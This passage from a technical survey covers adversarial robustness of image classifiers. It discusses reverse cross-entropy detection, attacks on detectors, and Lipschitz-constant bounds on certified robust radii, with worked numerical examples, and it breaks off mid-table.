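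Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, a paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference, wanted level incorrect classes for a different purpose. They hoped to recognise adversarial images and refuse to label them. Label smoothing would level the classes, but they objected that its optimum is biased, since the output settles at 0.9 or so and never approaches the one-hot label. Their alternative, reverse cross-entropy (RCE), has two steps:

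1. Train the network with cross-entropy against a reversed label, which is 0 for the true class and 1/(K − 1) for each of the others. Shown a horse, the network learns to give "horse" the lowest probability and to treat the other nine classes alike.
2. After training, multiply every logit by −1 before the softmax. The lowest logit becomes the highest, and equal logits stay equal.

Substituting pⱼ = (1 − p)qⱼ, with q the shares of the incorrect classes as before, splits the training loss into two parts and a constant:

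RCE loss = −ln(1 − p) + KL(u‖q) + ln(K − 1)

Here u is uniform over the incorrect classes, and p and q are computed before the network's logits change sign. The first part drives the true class's probability to zero and the second flattens the rest. Complement entropy equals ln(K − 1) − KL(q‖u), so RCE and COT measure unevenness with the KL divergence in opposite directions, as do label smoothing and the entropy bonus. An incorrect class with a tiny share before the sign change has a very high logit after it, and KL(u‖q) grows without limit as that share shrinks. RCE's penalty on a dominant runner-up is therefore unbounded, whereas complement entropy can fall by at most ln(K − 1).

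Pang and colleagues' second theorem bounds how far the final output can be from the ideal. Suppose every probability in the reversed output for a training image is within α of its target, where α is much smaller than 1/K. After the sign change, every probability is within α(K − 1)² of the one-hot label, and no two incorrect classes differ by more than 2α²(K − 1)². For ten classes and α = 0.001, the true class has a probability of at least 1 − 0.081 = 0.919, and the incorrect probabilities differ by at most about 0.00016.

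The second bound constrains the logits less than the α² suggests, because the incorrect probabilities are small, about 0.008 each. A difference of 0.00016 between them corresponds to a gap of about 0.02 between logits. Label smoothing allows a larger gap of about 0.18 for an error of 0.001 around its target of 1/90, and cross-entropy barely limits the relative sizes of the incorrect probabilities. RCE therefore flattens the incorrect probabilities better for the same training error.

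The first bound weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. Suppose there are a thousand classes, and the reversed output gives the true class 0.0001 and splits the rest evenly among the others. Every entry is then within a tenth of 1/K of its target. After the sign change, the true class has a probability of about 0.01, so the predicted label is correct but the confidence is low. Pang and colleagues tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a conference reviewer asked for ImageNet results.

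### Equal logits in the last hidden layer

The case for detection is geometric. Each logit is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. Requiring the nine incorrect classes to have equal logits imposes eight linear equations on those values, so the values that satisfy it lie on a flat set with eight fewer dimensions than the layer. Pang and colleagues call this set low-dimensional, but in the standard 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer has 64 values, it has up to 56 dimensions.

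The true class is unknown at test time, so their detection score, non-maximal entropy, is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities of every class except the predicted one. It equals complement entropy whenever the prediction is correct. With ten classes, the maximum score is ln 9. If a detector rejects any input that scores below a threshold near this maximum, an attacker who starts where the nine other classes have equal probabilities must keep them nearly equal on the way to the decision boundary. The attacker can then reach the boundary only where all ten logits nearly tie. Confidence there is barely above 1/10, which is itself a reason to suspect the input.

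For the second horse output, this increases the distance to a tie by about a third. The logits are 5 for the horse and 1.34 for each other class. Measured as Euclidean distance between lists of logits, the shortest way to a tie with deer is to lower the horse logit and raise the deer logit by 1.83 each, a distance of 2.59. The entropy score at that tie is 1.85, well below ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so a strict detector rejects it. Raising all nine incorrect logits together until they meet the falling horse logit takes a distance of 3.47.

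Without the detector, the attacker takes the shorter route, and the theorem gives no reason why equal probabilities for the wrong classes should lengthen it on their own. These distances are also between logits or hidden values, while an attacker has to keep changes to the pixels small. If a tiny change in the pixels can move the hidden values a long way, a longer route through the hidden layer requires very little extra change to the pixels.

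The argument has another gap because it considers only the nearest adversarial example. There is another set deep inside the deer region where the nine remaining classes have equal probability. An adversarial example in that set has an entropy score of ln 9 and high confidence in the wrong label, so it passes both tests.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that attacks do go that far. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when ordinary training continues long after the network fits its training images. The hidden vectors of each class gather at one point, the points for different classes spread out at equal angles, and the last layer's weights line up with them. A training image therefore has equal logits for all its incorrect classes, apart from differences in the constant terms. So plain cross-entropy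 approaches the arrangement that RCE is meant to create, at least on the training set.

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 until they reached neural collapse, then attacked the training images with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell to zero. The features of the perturbed images moved well past the decision boundary, to within a small angle of another class's centre, although the centres of different classes are 96 degrees apart. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the collapse. Adversarial training also produced neural collapse, but with perturbed images close to the correct centres, while TRADES, another robust training method, did not produce it. Neural collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

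Label smoothing produces the same geometry as RCE. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) treats each class's last-layer weights as a template and observes that, when the templates have the same length, an image with equal incorrect logits is equally far from all the wrong templates. Its plots of networks trained with label smoothing show tight clusters at the corners of regular triangles. On CIFAR-100, the clusters are tight for training images but spread towards the centre for validation images, so the geometry carries over only partly to new inputs. Label smoothing also nearly erases information about degrees of resemblance between classes. With one-hot labels, two breeds of poodle sit close together and blend gradually into the rest. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports the same equal spacing on a dataset of clothing images.

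### Detecting attacks that ignore the detector

RCE barely changes accuracy on unperturbed images. For ResNet-32, Pang and colleagues report an error of 7.02% with RCE and 7.13% with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, and 0.29% and 0.38% on MNIST. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, RCE was slightly worse, at 6.60% against 6.49%. Each difference is about ten images in 10,000, and a reviewer reasonably asked whether the differences were significant.

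For detection, they compared the network's confidence, non-maximal entropy and kernel density as scores. Kernel density measures how close an image's hidden vector lies to those of training images with the predicted label. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 100. The AUC is the chance that a random normal image scores higher than a random adversarial one, so 50 in the table is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. Each cell shows the result for cross-entropy first and RCE second.

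| Attack | Confidence | Non-maximal entropy | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5 → 92.6 | 66.9 → 91.4 | 99.7 → 98.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 → 0.7 | 64.6 → 70.2 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 16.4 → 64.1 | 37.1 → 77.8 | 84.2 → 93.9 |
| Saliency-map attack, which alters few pixels | 99.2 → 99.5 | 27.3 → 91.9 | 85.8 → 95.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5 → 99.6 | 50.2 → 94.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
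| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 0.0 → 0.2 | 28.8 → 53.6 | 75.4 → 91.8 |

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, RCE raises the entropy score from near chance to 94.7. But the entropy score adds nothing there, since plain confidence already achieves 99.5 on the cross-entropy network because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, where confidence is low. The high-confidence version continues until the wrong class has a clear lead, and the entropy score under RCE then drops to 53.6, as expected if the attack lands in the level region of the wrong class. RCE's most useful gain in the table is in kernel density against the same attack, from 75.4 to 91.8.

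The kernel-density baseline is also in some doubt. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and found that 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, which would make the detector worse than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the 95.3 that Pang and colleagues report for the same attack on an ordinary network. Pang and colleagues used a different network and set the width of the density kernel separately for each training method, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

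None of these attacks is designed to evade detection. In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, one reviewer called detecting such attacks "uninteresting" and said the problem had already been solved several times.

### Attacking the detector

The more informative test uses an attack that Carlini and Wagner built against the kernel-density detector. It minimises

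‖δ‖² + c · ( misclassification term + max(−ln density − η, 0) )

The last term penalises an image for looking unusual. Setting η to the median of −ln density over the training set makes this term zero only when the adversarial image looks more typical than half of the real training images. With ResNet-32, Pang and colleagues obtained these results:

| | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, RCE | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, RCE |
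|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distortion, in brightness steps out of 255 | 17.12 | 31.59 | 1.26 | 3.89 |
| Adversarial images that fail the density criterion | 1% | 77% | 0% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10 the attacker needs about three times the distortion, a real improvement over the same detector with ordinary training. But 88% of the adversarial images still pass, even though the criterion is strict enough to reject half of the training images. A usable detector would have to be more lenient, which would make the attacker's task easier.

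Pang and colleagues argue that the noise needed against RCE is so visible that the results hardly count as adversarial examples. Their MNIST pictures support this. The argument is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the root-mean-square distortion is 3.89 steps, less than half the 8 steps that researchers routinely allow.

They also tried a high-confidence version of this attack, and none of its images met the density criterion. They took this as evidence that it is difficult to fool the confidence and density scores together. But the attack also failed every time on the cross-entropy networks, so its failure can't be attributed to RCE. It seems much more likely that the attack was badly tuned for the harder task than that the two scores combined protect any network, which would be a remarkable discovery.

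When the attacker had no access to the defended network and crafted adversarial examples on a smaller substitute, fewer than 15% of the CIFAR-10 examples transferred. The detector's AUC was 84.9 when both networks were trained with reverse cross-entropy (RCE) and 75.0 when both were trained with cross-entropy.

All of these attacks come from the people who proposed the defence. After eight years, no independent attack designed to break RCE appears to have been published, probably more because few researchers are interested in it than because it has no weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) includes RCE in its survey of detection methods but repeats the original results.

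A theorem in Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) offers another way to judge such claims. A detector that either rejects or correctly labels any image perturbed by up to distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an image and is just as reliable up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and copies that label. The search always succeeds because the unperturbed original, which the detector accepts, is in range. Any image it finds lies within ε of the original, so the label is correct. The search is too slow to be practical, but it needs no extra training data, and nobody knows how to achieve robustness through slow computation alone. A detector is therefore suspect if it implies a classifier more robust than any known. Tramèr checked 14 published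 detectors, including the kernel-density detector with ordinary training, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

RCE was not among the 14, and its claim is believable largely because its results imply no such breakthrough. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 3.89 steps is an L2 distance of about 0.85 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The best adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison labelled 66% of images correctly under attacks of that size, without rejecting anything. With RCE, attacks succeed at an average distance of 0.85 even when a detector is used.

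### Levelling raw outputs across images

In *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023) used a loss that pulls the incorrect logits of all images in a batch towards one common value, whereas RCE equalises them only within each image. They reasoned that an attacker who cannot raise any incorrect logit can only lower the true one, and that the lack of a high logit would then reveal the attack. Their detector flags an image if its highest logit is below one threshold or its lowest logit is below another.

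On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 93.9% of the FGSM, BIM and PGD examples, with perturbations of 8 or 16 steps, and wrongly flagged 2.5% of normal images. This depended on an extra part of the training recipe, which perturbs a tenth of each batch with a short PGD attack on the true logit and applies only the levelling loss to those images. When Chyou and colleagues left that part out, detection of PGD at 8 steps fell from 94.2% to 23.5%. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, it fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. Without that part, the networks still tended to keep one logit high, so when the true logit dropped, a wrong one rose in its place. Levelling the incorrect logits on clean images had not prevented attackers from raising one of them on nearby inputs.

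The full method looks too good by Tramèr's test. Its classifier is about 86% accurate on clean images, and subtracting the false alarms and missed attacks leaves a claimed robust accuracy of about 79% at 16 steps. That implies a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 8 steps, but the best one in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% only at 4. Chyou and colleagues used only attacks that targeted the classifier and ignored the two thresholds, although they acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the second threshold by lowering the true class's logit carefully enough.

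## Local Lipschitz constants and the radius they guarantee

The third premise of the argument for flattening divides the logit margin, which is a difference between scores, by a local Lipschitz constant to get a distance between inputs that can be compared with the attacker's budget. This step is a theorem with a short proof, but several different quantities are called local Lipschitz constants, and the theorem holds only for the right one.

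### Global and local constants

Let g be a function that outputs a single number, such as the horse logit minus the deer logit. Its global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v

The local Lipschitz constant of a function f at x, for a radius R, is the smallest L for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v in the ball of radius R around x. It never exceeds the global constant. It never decreases as R grows, because a larger ball contains every pair of inputs in the smaller one. Some authors call any L that satisfies the inequality a Lipschitz constant. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, reserve the term for the smallest such L and call any larger value an upper bound.

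Avant and Morgansen's local constant also compares each input in the ball only with x itself. This constant is never larger than the one above, and it is enough for a robustness guarantee, which concerns only changes away from x. The constant over all pairs has a more convenient formula, though. If g is differentiable, it equals the largest gradient norm in the ball. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this identity for any convex set of inputs. Convexity matters because the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it, so g cannot change along that line faster than the largest gradient norm in the set.

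A function of one variable shows how much the choice of ball can matter. Suppose that the input is a single number t, that the image to classify is at t = 0, and that its margin is

- g(t) = 2 − 0.5t up to t = 2,
- g(t) = 1 − 10(t − 2) from t = 2 to t = 2.3,
- g(t) = −2 from there on.

The margin falls slowly from 2 to 1, then drops steeply and crosses zero at t = 2.1, so the robust radius is 2.1. The table compares this with the radii that local Lipschitz constants on different balls guarantee.

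| Radius R of the ball | Constant L | g(0)/L | Smaller of g(0)/L and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.05 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unlimited (global constant) | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best ball guarantees a radius of 2, very close to the true radius, while the global constant guarantees a tenth of that. The third column also shows why the guarantee must be capped at the ball's radius, because a local constant applies only inside its ball. Without the cap, a constant of 0.5 would suggest that the label is safe up to a distance of 4. This is false, because the constant holds only up to a distance of 2 and the steep drop comes just after that.

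Hein and Andriushchenko argued that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global Lipschitz constant mostly reflects the sharp transitions.

### From a margin to a radius

Hein and Andriushchenko proved the first input-specific guarantee of this kind by integrating the gradient along a line. The version below uses the mean value theorem instead, following *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). That paper is a sequel to their paper on CLEVER, a method that estimates local Lipschitz constants by sampling gradients.

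Let x be a correctly classified input. For each incorrect class j, let g_j be the true class's logit minus the logit of class j. The predicted label stays the same as long as every g_j remains positive.

1. Take any perturbation δ whose size ‖δ‖ₚ, in the chosen norm p, is at most R. By the mean value theorem, somewhere on the straight line from x to x + δ there is a point x + sδ, with s between 0 and 1, where the slope equals the average slope over the whole line:

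   g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∇g_j(x + sδ) · δ

2. By Hölder's inequality, the size of the last term is at most ‖∇g_j(x + sδ)‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

3. The point x + sδ lies in the ball, so its gradient norm is at most L_j, the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q in the ball. Hence

   g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j ‖δ‖ₚ

4. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ₚ is less than g_j(x)/L_j. If that is true for every incorrect class, no incorrect class can overtake the true one.

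The result is a certified radius:

robust radius ≥ min( min over j of g_j(x)/L_j , R )

Step 3 requires the cap R because its gradient bound holds only inside the ball. Weng and colleagues illustrate the same reasoning with a double cone. Near x, the graph of g_j stays between two lines through its value at x, with slopes L_j and −L_j, and the falling line reaches zero at a distance of g_j(x)/L_j.

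Anyone applying the theorem can choose R. A larger ball raises the cap but can also raise the constants, which lowers the quotients. Hein and Andriushchenko use a binary search to find the best compromise. They also point out that pixel values have a fixed range, so the maximum in step 3 only needs to cover the part of the ball that contains possible images.

The proof holds whether or not the predicted label is correct. If a network mistakes a horse for a deer, the same calculation with deer as the top class guarantees that the network makes this mistake throughout the ball. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, therefore describe a certificate as evidence that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets the radius of a misclassified input to zero so that such inputs do not count as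 robust.

### Networks with kinks

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem assumes that the logits are continuously differentiable. This rules out most image classifiers because they use the ReLU activation, max(0, u), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. Weng and colleagues extended the guarantee to ReLU networks. The straight line from x to x + δ crosses only a finite number of these kinks, so they applied the mean value theorem to each stretch between kinks and added up the changes. In their version, L_j is the steepest slope of g_j in any direction at any point of the ball, with one-sided slopes at the kinks.

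The logits must still be continuous. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. Its gradient with respect to the original pixels is then zero almost everywhere, but the logits can jump when a pixel crosses from one level to the next. Taking the largest gradient as the Lipschitz constant would give L = 0 and wrongly guarantee every radius, because no finite constant holds across a jump.

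### Why the gradient needs a different norm

The norms p and q in the proof are dual to each other. If the gradient is w, the largest value of w · δ that an attacker can reach with a perturbation δ of p-norm ε is ε‖w‖_q. The table shows this for two pixel values and the gradient (3, 4).

| Norm of the perturbation | Attacker's best use of the budget ε | Largest change | Norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
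| L1 (sum of the absolute changes) | Spend all of it on the second value | 4ε | L-infinity |
| L2 | Move in the direction of the gradient | 5ε | L2 |
| L-infinity | Change both values by ε | 7ε | L1 |

The difference between norms becomes very large with more pixels. If a margin of 2 depends linearly on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight of size 0.1, its gradient has an L2 norm of 5.54 and an L1 norm of 307.2. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.36 in the L2 norm but only 0.0065 in the L-infinity norm, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Dividing the margin by the gradient's L2 norm and reporting the result as an L-infinity radius would overstate the radius by a factor of about 55.

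### A linear classifier, where the bound is exact

Suppose that the input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that a linear classifier has three logits:

- horse: 2x₁
- deer: 0
- dog: −x₁ − 4x₂

At the input (1, 0), the logits are 2 for horse, 0 for deer and −1 for dog, so the classifier predicts horse, with deer as the runner-up. The margin function for each other class is the horse logit minus that class's logit. This is 2x₁ for deer and 3x₁ + 4x₂ for dog, with constant gradients (2, 0) and (3, 4).

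| Incorrect class | Margin at (1, 0) | Margin ÷ L, for L1 | Margin ÷ L, for L2 | Margin ÷ L, for L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

The smallest entry in each column is both the guaranteed radius and the robust radius. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.6 can move the input by (−0.36, −0.48), to (0.64, −0.48), where the horse and dog logits are both 1.28. Hein and Andriushchenko note that their bound is exact for every linear classifier. The gradient is the same everywhere, so step 3 does not loosen the bound, and the attacker can always choose a direction for which Hölder's inequality is an equality.

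The nearest decision boundary in this example is between horse and dog, although deer has a higher logit than dog. The gap between the horse and dog logits is larger than the gap between horse and deer, but it shrinks two and a half times as fast per unit of L2 distance. The logit margin alone therefore does not show which class an attacker can reach with the smallest perturbation.

### One constant for the whole output

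A cruder and very common version of the bound uses a single constant for all the logits together. Let L now limit how far the whole list of logits z can move, so that ‖z(u) − z(v)‖₂ ≤ L‖u − v‖₂, and let m be the logit margin. Then

robust radius ≥ m / (√2 L)

in the L2 norm. If L is a local constant, the cap R applies here too.

The √2 appears because the smallest change to the logits that creates a tie lowers the true logit by m/2 and raises the runner-up's by m/2. This moves the logit vector by √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. A perturbation of size ε moves the vector by at most Lε, so it cannot cause a tie while Lε is less than m/√2. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves the bound this way, using the distance from the current output to the nearest tie.

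The factor changes with the norm. Brau and colleagues give it as 2^(1/q) when inputs and outputs are measured in the same p-norm. In the L-infinity norm it is 2, because the true class's logit can fall by Lε while another class's logit rises by Lε. In the L1 norm it is 1, because the two changes can total at most Lε.

For the linear classifier above, L is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, about 4.16. The guaranteed L2 radius is 2/(1.414 × 4.16) ≈ 0.34, a little over half the true value of 0.6. The guaranteed radius is smaller partly because the formula combines the smallest margin, which is deer's, with a rate that has to cover every class.

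The rest arises because L also counts changes shared by all the logits. Adding 100x₁ to all three logits changes no prediction and leaves the separate constants for deer and dog at 2 and 5. But L rises to about 174, and the guaranteed radius falls from 0.34 to 0.008. The version with one constant per incorrect class is never worse if all the constants are exact, since L_j cannot exceed √2 L. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a certification method that uses such separate constants, derived from the weights of the network's layers.

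### A large constant does not prove fragility

The bound runs in one direction only: a small quotient doesn't show that an adversarial example is nearby. Bending one logit of the linear classifier makes this clear. Replace the dog logit with

−x₁ − 4x₂ − 2 max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5)

The new term is zero at the input (1, 0) and becomes active 0.1 away, on the side facing away from the boundary with dog. There, the margin of horse over dog now grows by 15 per unit of distance instead of 5. The term lowers the dog logit only where it is already below the horse logit, so every prediction stays the same and the robust radius is still 0.6. But any ball with a radius above 0.1 now has a constant of 15 for dog, so the best guarantee drops to 3/15 = 0.2. The constant tripled because the classifier became more confident in the right answer on one side of the image. This weakens the guarantee because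 the Lipschitz inequality limits increases in the margin as well as decreases, although only decreases can change the label.

A steep fall in the margin can also be harmless if it levels off before reaching zero. The bound is exact only if the margin falls at the maximum rate along the whole straight path to the nearest boundary. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks designed to come close to this. The networks' score equals the signed distance to the boundary, so it changes by exactly one per unit of distance.

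It is possible to recover some of the lost radius by using more information about the function. For twice-differentiable logits, Weng and colleagues start from the gradient norm b at the input itself and limit only how fast the gradient can change, with a bound a on the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. For a margin g, the guaranteed L2 radius is then

(−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a

again capped at R. With g = 3, b = 5 and a = 2, this is 0.54. The ordinary bound can use the same information by taking 5 + 2R as the largest gradient norm in the ball, and its best result is 0.5. The improvement comes from no longer assuming that the steepest gradient applies along the whole path.

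For real networks, the constants usually cannot be computed exactly. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites proofs that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. An upper bound on L_j keeps the guarantee valid but makes the guaranteed radius smaller, while a value below the true L_j can make the guarantee false. The simplest upper bound multiplies the constants of the separate layers. It is often far too high, so a huge computed constant may be due more to the method than to the network. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) find both theoretical and practical limits in the methods for computing the constant, but they think the constant itself may well support robust networks.

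Local upper bounds can guarantee a larger radius than global ones, partly because a ReLU unit that stays off throughout the ball contributes nothing to the change in the output. In Hein and Andriushchenko's one-hidden-layer networks, the guarantees from global constants averaged 21% to 69% of the local ones on MNIST, depending on how they trained the network, and 13% to 24% on CIFAR-10. The difference can be larger in deeper networks. For one MNIST image and a seven-layer network, Avant and Morgansen raised the guaranteed L2 radius from 0.0005 to 0.052 by switching to local bounds.

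Even so, the guaranteed radius can shrink while the adversarial perturbations found by attacks grow. Hein and Andriushchenko also tested kernel methods, which score an image by its similarity to training images. On MNIST, replacing the standard regulariser with their cross-Lipschitz one, which penalises differences between the logits' gradients, raised the average L2 size of the perturbations they found from 1.91 to 3.12, but the average guaranteed radius fell from 0.058 to 0.045. They attribute the weak guarantees for kernel methods to a loose upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which is plausible given that the average perturbations are between 30 and 70 times as large as the guaranteed radii.

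Proving that an input is fragile requires finding a nearby input with a different label. For a CIFAR-10 image and an eight-layer network, Avant and Morgansen guaranteed an L2 radius of 0.0042, and the smallest perturbation their attacks found was 2.6. The robust radius lies between these numbers, which differ by a factor of about 600.

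## Does flattening the incorrect classes widen the stable region?

Flattening raises the guaranteed radius only if training increases the logit margin (the second premise) without increasing the local Lipschitz constant by as large a factor (the fourth). No published theorem appears to settle either premise for COT or GCE, but short calculations from the bound show how much flattening can add to the margin and how little it controls the constant.

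### How much flattening adds to the margin

Let p be the probability of the true class and s the runner-up's share of the remaining 1 − p. The runner-up has a probability of (1 − p)s, so the logit margin is

margin = ln( p / (1 − p) ) + ln(1/s)

At a fixed p, flattening changes only the last term. That term is zero when the runner-up has all the remaining probability and ln(K − 1) when the incorrect classes share it equally. Flattening can therefore increase the margin by at most ln(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes, 4.60 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand.

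With ten classes and p = 0.9, the margin is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 if one rival holds the remaining 0.1, and ln 81 ≈ 4.39 if it is split equally among nine rivals. Most outputs start between these extremes, so flattening increases their margin by less than the full difference. The horse photograph's margin rises by 1.66, from 2 to 3.66. Higher confidence can increase the margin as much as flattening does. With a single rival, raising p from 0.9 to 0.988 also gives a margin of about 4.39. If confidence falls, the gain from flattening can disappear, since a flat output with p = 0.5 has a margin of only 2.20.

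Complement entropy is an imperfect measure of this gain, because it averages over all the incorrect classes while the margin depends on the strongest one. When two incorrect classes each hold half the remainder, C is 0.69. If one class instead holds 55% and the other eight split the rest evenly, C rises to 1.62, but the runner-up is stronger and the margin is 0.10 smaller. Small gradient steps on the logits avoid this problem. They lower the logit of every incorrect class whose share exceeds exp(−C), which always includes the runner-up until the shares are equal. So the second premise is sound as long as p does not fall.

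The gain is much smaller when measured in probabilities. At p = 0.9, full flattening doubles the logit margin but raises the gap between the two highest probabilities only from 0.80 to 0.889, or 11%. *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* (Wei, Zhou and Wu, 2023) gives the guaranteed radius as (p_a − p_b)/2L, where p_a and p_b are the two highest probabilities and L limits how fast the probabilities change. The logit and probability versions are both valid, but each needs its own Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that applying softmax to the output of a small network trained with cross-entropy greatly reduces the constant. So neither the doubling nor the 11% increase predicts how much the radius will grow.

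### Nothing in the loss limits the slope

Suppose a ten-class network gives each of the nine wrong classes a logit of 0 at every input. At the horse photograph, the horse logit is 4.39, and it falls by n per unit of L2 distance in one direction. Complement entropy is then at its maximum of ln 9 everywhere, so the wrong classes cannot be made any flatter. But the horse logit reaches 0, where it ties with the wrong classes, at a distance of 4.39/n, which is 0.44 for n = 10 and 0.0044 for n = 1,000. The COT and GCE losses at the photograph do not change with n, because they depend only on the probabilities there.

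A real network has to fit many photographs, but this does not rule out such behaviour. A network could set each class's logit to 4.39 at that class's training images, decrease it linearly to 0 at distance r from each of them, and keep it at 0 everywhere else. If r is less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes, every training image has p = 0.9 and equal probabilities for the incorrect classes. All ten logits still tie at distance r, however small r is. Raising the peak logit brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum without changing r. Training is unlikely to produce this network, which would be useless on new images, but the construction proves that a low training loss does not guarantee any particular radius.

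Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, proved a closely related theorem. It shows that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin, an arbitrarily small cross-entropy loss and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant at the same input. A large constant alone does not make an input fragile, but the classifier in their proof is fragile. Its true-class logit is A − nt at distance t along a fixed direction and its rival logit is always 0, so the margin falls to zero at distance A/n. They state the theorem for two classes, where complement entropy is always zero, and extend it to more classes by adding logits that affect neither the margin nor the prediction. If the added logits are also 0 everywhere, the classifier is the flat but steep network described above.

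Asante and colleagues wanted to save computation by attacking only some of the images in each training batch, and their experiments roughly indicate how much a margin reveals about an image's surroundings. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of each batch attacked, choosing images by margin gave 31.92% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, and choosing them at random gave 31.95%. A score based on how much the logits change between an image and an altered copy gave 38.49%. Choosing by margin did better than random choice on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny ImageNet. These results deserve limited weight because the baselines look undertrained. Attacking every image during training gave only 36.09% on CIFAR-10, while Wei and colleagues report 52.37% under PGD for a similar network.

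Large margins can also force the Lipschitz constant up. Take a horse photograph and a deer photograph a distance d apart, both classified correctly with a margin of at least m. On the line between them, the horse logit minus the deer logit must fall from at least m to at most −m. The Lipschitz constant of this difference is therefore at least 2m/d on any ball that contains both photographs. COT and GCE reward larger margins without limit, so they put no ceiling on the constant either. A network can still be robust if it stays nearly level around each photograph and changes steeply halfway between them, as in the ideal that Hein and Andriushchenko described, but neither loss has a term that controls where the steep change occurs.

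In practice, the decision boundary can be very close to the image. Brau and colleagues mapped the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image, on a plane containing the direction in which the margin initially falls fastest. The margin was 10.2 at the image, so the predicted class had a probability of at least 0.9997. It fell to 0 within an L2 distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about a third of one brightness step per value.

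This is an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. Flattening can add at most 2.20 to the margin, which at that rate would move the boundary outwards by only 0.015. Even with the enlarged margin of 12.4, the average slope would have to be about 25, roughly a sixth of the measured one, for the boundary to reach 0.5, a common L2 budget for attacks on CIFAR-10.

For comparison, Brau and colleagues mapped a network built so that its logits can never change by more than the L2 distance the input moves. It had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. Although its margin was one-thirtieth of the ResNet's, its guaranteed radius was more than three times the distance at which the ResNet failed. The ResNet's slope of 146 was measured on one image after conventional training, so it may not be typical of GCE. However, Chen and colleagues used the same architecture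 and dataset for GCE, and with slopes this large, flattening would have very little effect unless it also made the network less steep.

### Rescaling changes the loss but not the boundary

A network can double every logit by doubling the weights and constants of its last layer. This changes the losses but leaves the guaranteed radius and every prediction unchanged. For the flat horse output, it raises p from 0.811 to 0.994 and leaves complement entropy at its maximum. Cross-entropy falls from 0.21 to 0.006, and GCE with α = 1/3 falls from −0.93 to −0.998. Training can therefore keep lowering either loss without changing the stable region.

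For the peaked horse output, GCE rewards the opposite change. The table assumes that the margin's local Lipschitz constant is originally 4 and that the ball is large enough that its radius doesn't limit the guarantee.

| Logits | Margin | Constant | Guaranteed radius | p | Complement entropy | Cross-entropy | GCE, α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 1.99 | 0.77 | −0.70 |
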